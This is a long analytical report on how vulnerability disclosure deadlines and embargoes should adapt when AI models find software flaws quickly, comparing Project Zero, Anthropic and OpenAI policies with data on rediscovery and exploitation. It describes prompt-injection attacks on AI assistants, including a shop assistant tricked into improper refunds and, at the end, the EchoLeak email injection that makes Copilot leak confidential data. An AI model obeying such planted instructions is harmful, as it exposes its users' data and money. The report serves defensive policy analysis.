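| No deadline | Day 60 | £15,000 | £60,000 | £75,000 |
| Publication on day 30 raises losses to £5,000 a day | Day 30 | £30,000 | £30,000 | £60,000 |
| Publication on day 30 raises losses to £2,000 a day | Day 42 | £21,000 | £55,000 | £76,000 |
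| Publication on day 30 raises losses to £5,000 a day, but the vendor cannot finish before day 60 | Day 60 | £15,000 | £180,000 | £195,000 |

A deadline gives the best result in this example if publication would hurt the vendor enough to make it hurry. If the vendor cannot work any faster, the same deadline gives attackers 30 days to exploit a flaw that is public but not yet fixed. The example also assumes that users install the fix on the day it comes out, and many do not.

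Arora and colleagues found that keeping a flaw secret for longer does not always produce a better fix. They favour a shorter secret period when some users can protect themselves without a fix, as the shop could by switching off its refund tool. Users who have no such option may then be worse off.

For a flaw in a rented model, λ may be close to zero. If customers trick a shop's AI assistant into paying improper refunds, the shop loses the money, while the model's provider loses little unless the shop cancels its contract.

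### How the deadlines have moved

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. From 2021, it gave vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users 30 more to install the fix. In November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would drop the extra 30 days and publish details 90 days after reporting a flaw, even if it is not fixed. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

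Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the example of a vendor that releases a fix on day 47. The details appear on day 90, as they would without a fix. Under the 2021 rule they would have appeared 30 days after the fix, on day 77, so vendors that release fixes quickly currently have the details kept secret for longer than before. That will change as the limit falls. With a 60-day limit, a vendor that releases a fix on day 58 leaves its customers two days to install it before the details appear.

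Silvanovich argues that those 30 days had already stopped protecting anyone. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old software with the repaired version. AI models have made this so fast that she considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume no delay between a fix and the first attack. Models also help attackers find flaws on their own and make it more likely that several people find the same one.

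She also has a practical reason. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it cannot negotiate with every vendor over whether a repair is complete. It will still track which flaws remain open, but this will no longer affect when it publishes the details.

The vendors that Project Zero consulted raised three objections to shortening the deadline immediately. Attackers would get details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their repair process. Vendors might put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones from people who set no deadline. And a vendor that saw no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich cites these concerns as reasons for shortening it in steps.

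The deadline is the same whatever a flaw's severity, because in her view severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is a good reason to fix minor flaws promptly, but a weaker reason to treat all unfixed flaws alike on publication day, since publishing a severe one can do much more damage. Project Zero limits the problem by reporting only flaws of substantial severity.

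Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) came three days after Project Zero's announcement. For flaws that Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027, it cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- or critical-severity flaws and to 45 days for the rest. If a maintainer does not respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

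According to Anthropic, the old limit was based on the assumptions that people write fixes at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw soon. It now sees flaws rediscovered more often, and models can help write the fixes. To ease the pressure on maintainers, Anthropic promises to include guidance with each report, add a patch or other protection where possible, and agree on a pace before sending one project many findings.

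OpenAI had a similar expectation but adopted nearly the opposite policy. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) predicted that its models would find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take more collaboration and time to repair. OpenAI therefore left its timelines open-ended. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) makes private reporting the default, but lets the company publish without consent if, for example, a vendor is unreachable or has not acted diligently.

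| | Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual limit | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 30 days for high or critical severity, 45 for the rest | None |
| After an early fix | Details still wait for the set day, unless the vendor asks for earlier publication | Full technical details follow 30 days after the fix | Details usually wait for the vendor's consent |
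| If attackers are already exploiting the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | OpenAI may publish without consent |
| Exceptions | Cases where delay would prevent very widespread harm, five in 12 years | Software that is hard to update, flaws in shared technical standards, and AI findings that no person has reviewed | OpenAI may depart from the policy as it sees fit |

These policies differ partly because the companies wrote them at different times. In mid-2025, OpenAI was mainly concerned with how long good repairs would take. By late 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic were more worried about what attackers could find in the meantime.

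All three policies cover software in general, including the software around AI models. They would suit an outdated search library on the shop's server or a faulty chat window from a supplier. They suit a jailbreak less well, because the finder and the developer may not agree that it is a flaw, and the developer may have no patch to release.

### Adapting disclosure to AI

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that the US Food and Drug Administration expects coordinated disclosure from medical device makers, and that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires it of software manufacturers. But they think the process needs substantial changes for machine learning, partly because people expect models to make mistakes. A spam filter's vendor learns very little from one spam message in an inbox, but an easy method for getting any message past the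 filter is worth reporting.

Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel process, coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. This covers bias and other harms that do not involve an attacker, as well as security problems. The process has three main parts:

- The vendor publishes an extended model card, a document that describes what the complete system is for, how well it should perform and which known problems it will not fix soon.
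- An independent panel decides disputes between the finder and the vendor, and can look at confidential data that the vendor would not publish.
- Software checks automatically that the reported behaviour occurs, and repeats the check later in case a new version of the model brings the flaw back.

If the shop's card stated that the assistant never sends money to an unknown payment card, a single improper refund would be a flaw, but a single wrong answer about returns would not be if the card stated that such answers are correct 99% of the time. The panel matters because the vendor may be the only party able to verify a report and may prefer to reject it.

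The card's weakness is that the vendor writes it. A vendor could list prompt injection as a known problem and so put every report about it out of scope. Microsoft's bounty, which Cattell and colleagues cite as a model of clear scope, handles this better. It generally excludes prompt injections but accepts those that obtain privileged information from other users.

Even a valid report may go to the wrong place. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know which reporting routes existed. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Hardly any forms included a question about whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to prioritise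 reports.

FLARE-AI, a tool built by Longpre and colleagues, replaces several forms with one. The form has six required fields and begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool stops the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. For other flaws, the finder can download the report or send it to a selection of developers, security agencies and incident databases at the same time.

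This would spare someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models from filling in a form for each. It also creates more copies of the record. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that centralising information about flaws can attract attackers, and designed the tool not to store reports by default. They tested prototypes with security researchers, but have not yet measured whether the tool brings in more reports or speeds up repairs.

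The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026), says that open programmes for finding ways round a model's safeguards bring in more varied findings, while invitation-only ones make risks easier to manage. It suggests a hybrid might combine these advantages by letting anyone take part and giving trusted testers extra access. Parsons, chief operating officer of Intigriti, which sells both public and private programmes, recommends public programmes with a narrow scope as another way to limit the risk. He thinks public programmes are where many researchers learn the skills that private ones need.

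Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have an independent clearinghouse run the process. It would accept jailbreak reports all year, check who the finders are, and grade each report against a standard scale that developers helped write. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. When the embargo ended, the finder could publish with credit and receive a reward paid by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

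Proposals for an independent body to handle reports of AI flaws take CERT/CC as their model. It has passed reports between finders and software vendors since 1988, and no single vendor can indefinitely suppress a finding reported there. An independent body would also reduce two conflicts of interest. Developers now grade the severity of flaws in their own systems, and legal scholars have warned that fear of lawsuits may discourage a company from recording a danger, because the record could later help someone prove negligence.

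Publishing repair times could put pressure on developers even if the full details of each jailbreak were withheld. If one company fixed serious jailbreaks in 10 days on average and another took 90, customers and regulators could see the difference, while attackers would learn almost nothing about how to repeat the jailbreaks.

The clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for every major developer's models, which would make it a very attractive target. It would also need protection from the influence of developers, who would pay for the rewards. Developers would have to agree that a timely fix is possible, but Google believes that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

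### Whether confidentiality still protects anyone

Valsorda no longer thinks the old exchange makes sense. In his view, language models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and both maintainers and attackers can run them. He admits that the best models are not open to everyone, but expects freely available ones to catch up within one to three months. An outside report then no longer provides rare insight, and keeping it secret matters much less, because an attacker can use a model to find the same flaw.

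Valsorda says the hard part is deciding which of a model's many suspected flaws are real. He sees little difference between sorting through a model's output and sorting through reports from strangers, so maintainers may protect users better by running their own checks and fixing flaws quickly. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their reporting channels for a month, he first thought they had gone too far, but later found he had no good argument against the closure.

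Events since then partly support him. In 2026 the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. One case is not enough to tell how often separate searches of the same public code find the same flaw.

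Valsorda's description of the bottleneck weakens his conclusion. If attackers also struggle to tell real flaws from false alarms, a confirmed report with steps to reproduce the attack spares them the work that now takes longest. Keeping that report private for a few weeks still has some value, even if anyone could find the flaw.

He is also writing about open-source software, whose code anyone can give to a model. The shop's refund rules, system instructions and tool permissions are private, so an attacker has to discover them by sending messages to the assistant, which takes time and leaves traces. The shop's own flaws should therefore stay secret for longer than flaws in the public software it has installed.

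### The backlog of repairs

Shorter deadlines depend on maintainers keeping up, and recent figures suggest many cannot. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic itself reports some of the findings to open-source maintainers and keeps a public ledger of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a review by the security firm VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed. *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the ledger also had 5,087 entries marked as disclosed on 2 November, so the recorded fixes came to about 4% of that number.

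VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes. VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with a total of 37,966 findings, which makes the backlog look much worse than it is, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has yet reported to them. EconoTimes says the larger number counts candidates produced by models. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009.

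In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and found that only part of it held up. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products, so it is weak evidence of how well large companies are coping.

By the end of November, 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects had confirmed fixes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That was nearly three times as many as four weeks earlier, but about seven in eight flaws still had no confirmed fix. The increase probably reflects slow record-keeping as well as faster work, since a maintainer can repair a flaw without telling Anthropic.

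In the worked example, a deadline does the most harm in this situation, when the vendor cannot finish in time and publication helps only attackers. Anthropic will soon test this in practice. It is giving maintainers another 30 days to deal with high- and critical-severity flaws that have passed the old 90-day limit, and then plans to publish the reports. Some maintainers may have put these flaws aside and will now act. Others may be volunteers with hundreds of reports and no time to deal with them, and outsiders can't easily tell which are which.

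Poor reports make the backlog worse. VulnCheck found that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service as not being vulnerabilities. Anthropic does not apply its new deadlines to unreviewed findings from that service. That seems right, because a maintainer should not have to prove by a deadline that a flaw does not exist.

AI may also speed up repairs. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that found, checked and wrote patches for 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Each flaw could let someone with limited access gain more control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or roughly $1,270 per flaw, which is cheap for a large company but not for a volunteer. Maintainers still have to review each patch, and users have to install it.

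### OpenAI's staged plan

The two PHP flaws led OpenAI to propose something between open-ended secrecy and a fixed publication date. PHP's volunteers and companies could not simply repair the code and announce it, because attackers might start work within hours while hosting companies were still installing the fix. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the five stages of the plan, which OpenAI intends for critical flaws that affect many products at once:

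1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also use advanced models to look for ways round it.
2. Organisations that can protect many users get an early warning. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, and a security firm might write filters that block the attack.
3. The group informs government bodies.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
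5. After releasing the fix, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

Maintainers decide which organisations learn about a flaw first. OpenAI suggests they consider whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs to act, and whether it can keep a secret. Each organisation in the group receives only the details its job requires. A firm that watches for attacks may need only the signs an attack leaves in a network log, while a firm that builds filters may need a working exploit. The group would reconsider its timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers began to use it, or slow repairs were increasing the danger.

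A small shop would probably learn about the flaw only when the fix came out. It could still be protected earlier if its hosting company blocked the attack, perhaps without explaining why. This is an advantage over a plain deadline, under which a large hosting company and a criminal get the same details on the same day.

The PHP response also showed how easily the arrangement can fail. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, reports that the companies involved nearly kept the flaws secret until the patches were ready in October, but the process broke down at the release. Companies around the world hurried to install the patches, and many websites went offline as a precaution.

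The plan gives maintainers more control than Project Zero does, which also gives them more opportunity to delay. A vendor that bears little of its users' losses could keep a flaw in the plan's early stages for months. A publication deadline, agreed when the finder first reports the flaw, would limit that risk and still let maintainers decide who learns of the flaw sooner. OpenAI has not proposed a deadline, and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long the disclosure period should be.

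## Whether publication brings attacks that would not have come anyway

How long a flaw should stay secret depends on how likely attackers are to find it themselves and how much publishing it would help them. People who favour secrecy tend to assume that attackers rarely find a flaw on their own and gain a lot from reading about it. People who favour short disclosure deadlines, such as Silvanovich, think attackers now find so many flaws on their own that secrecy protects users less than it used to.

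A simple model combines the two. Let u be the chance that attackers find and use a flaw unaided during some period, and s the chance that a published description would bring an attack if they had not. Publication then adds this much to the chance of an attack:

added chance = s × (1 − u)

If s is 50%, publication adds 45 percentage points when u is 10%, but only 5 when u is 90%. "They would have found it anyway" is therefore a good reason to publish an unfixed flaw only when attackers would very probably have found it soon. If hardly anyone would act on the description, s might be 1%, and publication would add little whatever u is.

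The model includes whether an attack happens but not how many attacks there are. A group that finds a flaw privately may use it quietly against ten companies, while publishing the steps for exploiting it may lead hundreds of thieves to do so.

### Older estimates of rediscovery

In 2017 the research organisation RAND estimated that outsiders independently find about 5.7% of secret flaws each year. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of Black Hat conference slides, cites that figure and gives the average life of such a flaw as 6.9 years. According to the slides, the percentage changes considerably with the length of time examined.

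*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that two or more people had independently discovered 12.7% of the flaws it studied across several products. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9% for Android between 2016 and 2017. The team had first published higher figures. Schneier's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* reported that 15% to 20% of flaws were found independently by two or more people within a year. The team then discovered a problem in its Chrome data. Lawfare's *What You See Is What You Get* explains the correction and gives a share for Chrome alone of 6% to 9%, depending on the time window.

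The two teams studied different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from a private group whose members deal in exploits, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. People who sell exploits have a reason to look where others do not, and to hold on to the flaws they expect to last. Herr and colleagues used reports on popular products, where many people look for flaws to earn the same rewards. They could also count duplicate reports that reached the vendor, while RAND could usually learn that someone else had found a flaw only once it became public.

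Neither estimate measures attackers directly. Duplicate reports of a flaw come mostly from honest people, and an attacker who finds a flaw does not report it. Project Zero (2019) acknowledged that it cannot know for sure whether an attacker had already found a flaw it reported, though it believed this happened regularly enough to justify a disclosure deadline.

### What a yearly rate means for an embargo

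An embargo lasts weeks, so a yearly figure needs converting. If the chance of rediscovery is the same every day and y is the chance over a year, then:

chance of rediscovery in t days = 1 − (1 − y)^(t/365)

| Chance over a year | Over 7 days | Over 30 days | Over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's estimate) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 5.5% | 16% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 17% | 43% |

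If the rate is 10% a year, a 90-day embargo is fairly safe, and shortening it to 30 days lowers the risk by less than two percentage points. At 90% a year, the same change cuts the risk from 43% to 17%. The case for shorter deadlines therefore depends almost entirely on whether the rate has risen. Even when the 90-day risk is 43%, with s at 50%, publishing an unfixed flaw at the start of the 90 days would add about 28 percentage points to the chance of an attack.

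Rediscovery probably does not happen at a constant rate. Herr and colleagues found that for Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came in the first month after the original disclosure. For Chrome, more than 6% of flaws were therefore found again within a month, compared with the 0.9% that a constant rate of 10.8% a year would give.

Two people might find the same flaw at nearly the same time because both read about a new technique, or because a new feature just introduced the flaw. A new AI model could have the same effect on a larger scale, since thousands of people can point it at the same code in the week it comes out. If discoveries cluster like this, short embargoes would be more dangerous than the table suggests, and long ones would be safer after the first few weeks.

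### What has changed by 2026

Flaws that went unreported for years are now turning up quickly. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed a decade of public vulnerability records. Where they could date the code, severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025. RAND's estimate came from years when such flaws tended to survive, so it is a poor guide to the present.

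More people can also find flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders in the public records from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025. First-time finders received 70% of the credits. Few records name the tool a finder used, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI.

*Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, treat any flaw a person finds with AI help as public from the start. Their guidance assumes that several researchers tend to find such a flaw within a single day. If someone else had even a 50% chance of finding a given flaw each day, a seven-day embargo would fail more than 99% of the time.

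That assumption comes from the maintainers' experience with incoming reports, not from a controlled measurement, but it has some support. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman says that different groups report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the nearly 1,000 kernel flaws that OpenAI's automated system found. That share is far above the 2017 estimates, but it doesn't cover a fixed period, so it can't be converted into a yearly rate. Linux is also about the most heavily searched code there is.

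Two experiments tested whether models could find known flaws again. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten inexpensive models old code from eight open-source projects, containing 95 flaws that the security company AISLE had found with AI. A find counted only if the model correctly identified the piece of code, the cause, the conditions for an attack and the harm. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four attempts, for a total of $128. Three cheap models, with twelve attempts split among them, found 70 for $66, or less than a dollar per flaw.

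These numbers overstate how easily an attacker would find the flaws. Simecek and colleagues, who work for AISLE, told each model which files to examine, typically about 900 lines of code in all, whereas an attacker would start with the whole project. These flaws also suit AI models better than the average flaw does, because an AI system had already found every one of them. The models reported three to four findings for each flaw they rediscovered, and an attacker would have to work out which to pursue.

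*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reported much weaker results, even though its models were also told where to look. GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, and stronger models have come out since. The difficulty of the code may explain part of the difference. In HoF-Bench, the best model found all 24 flaws in JavaScript, a language common on websites, but only 28 of 45 in C, the language used for much of the internet's basic software.

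The rediscovery rate has probably risen a great deal for public code, and most for web applications that a cheap model can read. No single row of the table fits every flaw. A flaw in a small JavaScript project may now belong close to the 90% row or beyond it, while a subtle flaw in C that took an expensive search to find could still belong near the top of the table.

### How much a description helps

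Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that after full publication, attacks came earlier in a flaw's life and spread faster and further, but their total volume did not change. If that still holds, publication mainly leaves users less time before attacks begin, which matters mostly to those who have not yet installed a fix.

Comparisons of this kind are difficult because finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish in full. They may do it because a vendor ignored them or because the flaw is striking, and striking flaws attract attackers anyway. A researcher can compare flaws of similar severity in similar products, but can't easily measure how attractive each one was to attackers.

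Another clue is how soon attacks follow disclosure. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7, which tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026. The average gap between disclosure and attack was three days. That average covers only flaws that were attacked, and most published flaws never are.

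In February 2026, a flaw that the AI research agent Hacktron AI had found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software became public. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. Even if each group had a 90% chance of finding the flaw unaided within a year, its chance of finding it in that particular week would have been only about 4%. The six groups' attacks almost certainly had a common cause, most likely the announcement or the fix.

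A cluster of attacks after publication can make publication seem more harmful than it was. Security companies learn what an attack looks like when the details come out, so they then notice attacks they would have missed a month earlier. Lbath and colleagues cite older research in which attacks on unknown flaws went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Sometimes a vendor announces a flaw because someone has already used it in an attack.

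The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. Lbath and colleagues studied the flaws it listed within 90 days of their public record. In each year from 2022 to 2026, 24% to 30% of these listings came on or before the day of the record, so publishing the record cannot have caused those attacks, though it may have caused many of the others. The share has not risen or fallen steadily, and the median delay has stayed between two and five days.

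The incident-response firm Mandiant reports a much sharper change. In 2018 and 2019, the first attack it saw came an average of 63 days after the fix. By 2023 the average was 5 days, and Mandiant estimates that in 2025 the first attack came an average of 7 days before the fix. The two measures start from different events, and a few very early attacks can lower an average without changing a median. Most of the drop in Mandiant's figures happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI cannot explain that part.

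### Experiments with AI models

Researchers can directly test how much a published description helps an attacker by giving an AI agent the same flaw with and without it. Fang and colleagues did this in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). Their agent, running on GPT-4, exploited 87% of 15 known flaws with the public description and 7% without it. The agent could rarely find a flaw on its own, so an attacker using it would have depended on publication for nearly all successful attacks.

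By 2026 models need much less help. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit combining four flaws and built attacks on several operating systems on its own. Restricting the strongest models delays the spread of this ability but does not prevent it. GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, came out four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues report that in Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview.

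Public information still speeds up attackers' work. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines within hours, starting from published fixes. GLM 5.3 developed attacks against six Firefox releases using only what was public when each release came out. In these experiments, the fix itself gave the attacker a starting point, so withholding the written description of the flaw would not have prevented the attacks.

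Such results do not replace Fang and colleagues' comparison. They come from experiments with different flaws, tools and budgets, so subtracting one success rate from another would not measure how much a description of the flaw helped. The gap of 80 percentage points from 2024 has very likely narrowed, since models have become much better at finding flaws unaided, but measuring it again would require running the same models on the same flaws with and without the description.

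For flaws in AI systems themselves, Nasr and colleagues' attack on the MELON defence comes close to such a test. Keeping the defence's design secret stopped only about one attack in five. Chen and colleagues' replays suggest that exact steps can help attackers much more than a general account does, at least if they would otherwise just ask an agent to misbehave.

### Disclosures and attacks in 2026

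Publication does not seem to bring attacks reliably. If it did, the surge in disclosures in 2026 should have brought many more of them. According to Markovic, Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January and 10,740 in August. It recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attackers used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, evidence of exploitation first appeared for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. That number equals 1.4% of the flaws published in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

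| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws per month (Google) | 10.6 | 17.6, January to August |
| Exploited flaws per month that Google rates high risk | 2.3 | 9.4, January to August |
| Flaws per month that attackers used before the vendor knew of them (Google) | 8 | 11, January to August |
| Newly exploited flaws as a share of those published (VulnCheck) | 1.9%, first half | 1.4%, first half |
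| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication (VulnCheck) | 194 | About 200, first half |

The two shares differ because VulnCheck also counts flaws from earlier years whose exploitation came to light in 2026. Only about 200 of its cases reached its catalogue within 31 days of publication, or roughly 0.6% of the flaws published in those six months. That figure is closer to Google's, and to the risk that a newly published flaw will be exploited in its first month.

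A fall in the share of published flaws that are exploited is weak evidence that publication has become safer. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, leaves this share out, partly because more organisations can now issue official records. If a company starts filing records for hundreds of minor flaws that it used to fix without announcement, the share falls even though attackers haven't changed what they do.

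The number of attacks is more informative, but Google and VulnCheck disagree about it. VulnCheck describes early exploitation as steady because its count of about 200 is similar to its counts for 2024 and 2025. Google's monthly count rose by two thirds. If Google's high-risk cases are part of its total, they account for the whole increase, because the other exploited flaws stayed at about eight a month. VulnCheck's count includes many flaws in plugins for the website software WordPress, which could hide a rise among the most dangerous flaws.

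Publication might matter for flaws that attackers start using only after the vendor knows about them. Subtracting the other flaws from Google's totals shows that these rose from two or three a month in 2025 to six or seven a month in 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn fixes, announcements and sample attacks into working exploits more quickly, which would fit the increase.

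Other evidence suggests the opposite. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time between a flaw being recorded and public exploit code appearing was five days in 2026, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. Rapid7 found that only 8% of the threat reports it tracked described AI playing an operational part. Its vice president of intelligence, Christiaan Beek, said that a matching explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized".

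Flaws found by AI do not seem more likely to be attacked than others. VulnCheck counted 1,061 of them and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. Google found AI-discovered flaws more dangerous on average. Half of them let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws, so a larger share of them might come under attack in time. As The Next Web notes, evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after disclosure, and the main AI systems for finding flaws started work only in April and May.

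None of these counts goes beyond September, so they may miss changes in how attackers worked during the autumn. Monthly disclosures rose again in that period, to nearly 17,000 in October by Lbath and colleagues' count.

### Flaws in AI software

Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, and vendors and researchers disclosed more than 1,500 of them in 2026. Half of the 2026 flaws affect frameworks for building AI agents, such as Langflow and Flowise. A company might use one of these to connect a model to its customer database, email and payment system without writing much code. VulnCheck also lists attacks on tools for building models and on gateways that pass requests to models.

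Attackers have already exploited Langflow, an agent framework. The Next Web reports that they combined two flaws to get in, collected login details that were probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed software that mines cryptocurrency, and tried to reach other machines. They wanted computing power and access to models, which a company that uses an agent framework is likely to have.

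When The Next Web reported the attacks, neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue. A study that relies on the catalogue would have missed them, so the steady median of two to five days may be weak evidence about AI software. To judge whether publication prompted the Langflow attacks, an investigator would need the date of each disclosure and logs from before that date, and a small company may not have kept those logs.

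The shop's own assistant differs even more from the software in these records. Nobody issues an official record for a badly written refund rule, and the rise in rediscovery of flaws in public code doesn't directly apply to private rules. A leaked report with the exact messages could help a thief more than an announcement of a Linux flaw would help someone who can already read the fix.

### How to separate the causes

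Public records can identify attacks that came before publication and so were not caused by it. They can also show attacks clustering just after publication. But they usually cannot separate the effect of the written description from the effects of the fix, the sample attack and closer monitoring for intruders, because these tend to arrive within days of one another.

Lbath and colleagues face a similar problem in explaining why attacks recorded in the catalogue have not sped up even though disclosures have more than doubled. Defenders may have coped with the larger load, or attackers may not yet use AI at scale or in ways the catalogue captures. The records fit both explanations, which call for different policies. If defenders are coping, they may be able to handle faster publication, but if attackers have just been slow to adopt the tools, attacks could soon speed up.

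Differences in disclosure rules offer a better test. The Linux maintainers publish each fix but withhold the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the flaw), so researchers could compare attacks on those flaws with attacks on similar ones in projects that publish both. Project Zero's disclosure deadline drops from 90 days to 60 on 2 February 2027, and flaws it reports in the weeks before and after that date should differ mainly in how long their details stay secret. Project Zero will still track which flaws remain unfixed, so researchers could study those separately, since they are the cases where publication is most likely to do harm.

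## Whether flaws in AI systems can be fixed before details spread

An embargo on a flaw's details protects users if someone repairs the flaw before the embargo ends. This is reasonable to expect with ordinary software. In *Securing AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) cite the Software Engineering Institute's view that a vendor who learns of a flaw will usually fix it. A flaw in an AI system may have no fix, and Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, consider how disclosure should work in that case an open question. Without a repair, a 90-day embargo only delays the danger by 90 days, unless owners use the time to limit what their systems can access.

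How much an embargo can achieve depends on where the flaw is:

| Location of the flaw | Repair | Who has to act | When exact steps become fairly safe to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that owners run themselves, such as the shop's search library | A patch | The vendor, then every owner | Once most owners have installed the patch |
| A service that the vendor hosts | A correction on the vendor's servers | The vendor | Once the correction works |
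| The model's behaviour | Retraining, or a filter around the model | The developer of every model that has the weakness | Hard to say, because a variant may still work |
| Model weights that anyone can download | A new version, or protections outside the model | Everyone who runs a copy | Possibly never, for people who keep the old version |

A single attack often uses flaws in more than one of these places, so the vendor may be able to stop it by fixing only the easiest flaw.

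### Patches and central corrections

Code that owners run themselves has a patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation. If the shop's chat window is a plugin that thousands of other websites also use, the vendor can release a fix within a week, but most of those websites can remain vulnerable for months. A vendor that hosts the service avoids this delay because it can apply the fix for every customer at once.

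Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions about a worker's emails and files, is one such service. In January 2025 the security start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack, which Aim gave that name. The email contains instructions for Copilot, worded like ordinary business text. When the worker later asks a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files, follows the instructions and puts confidential data into a web address. The worker's software contacts that address automatically, so the data leaves without the worker clicking a link.

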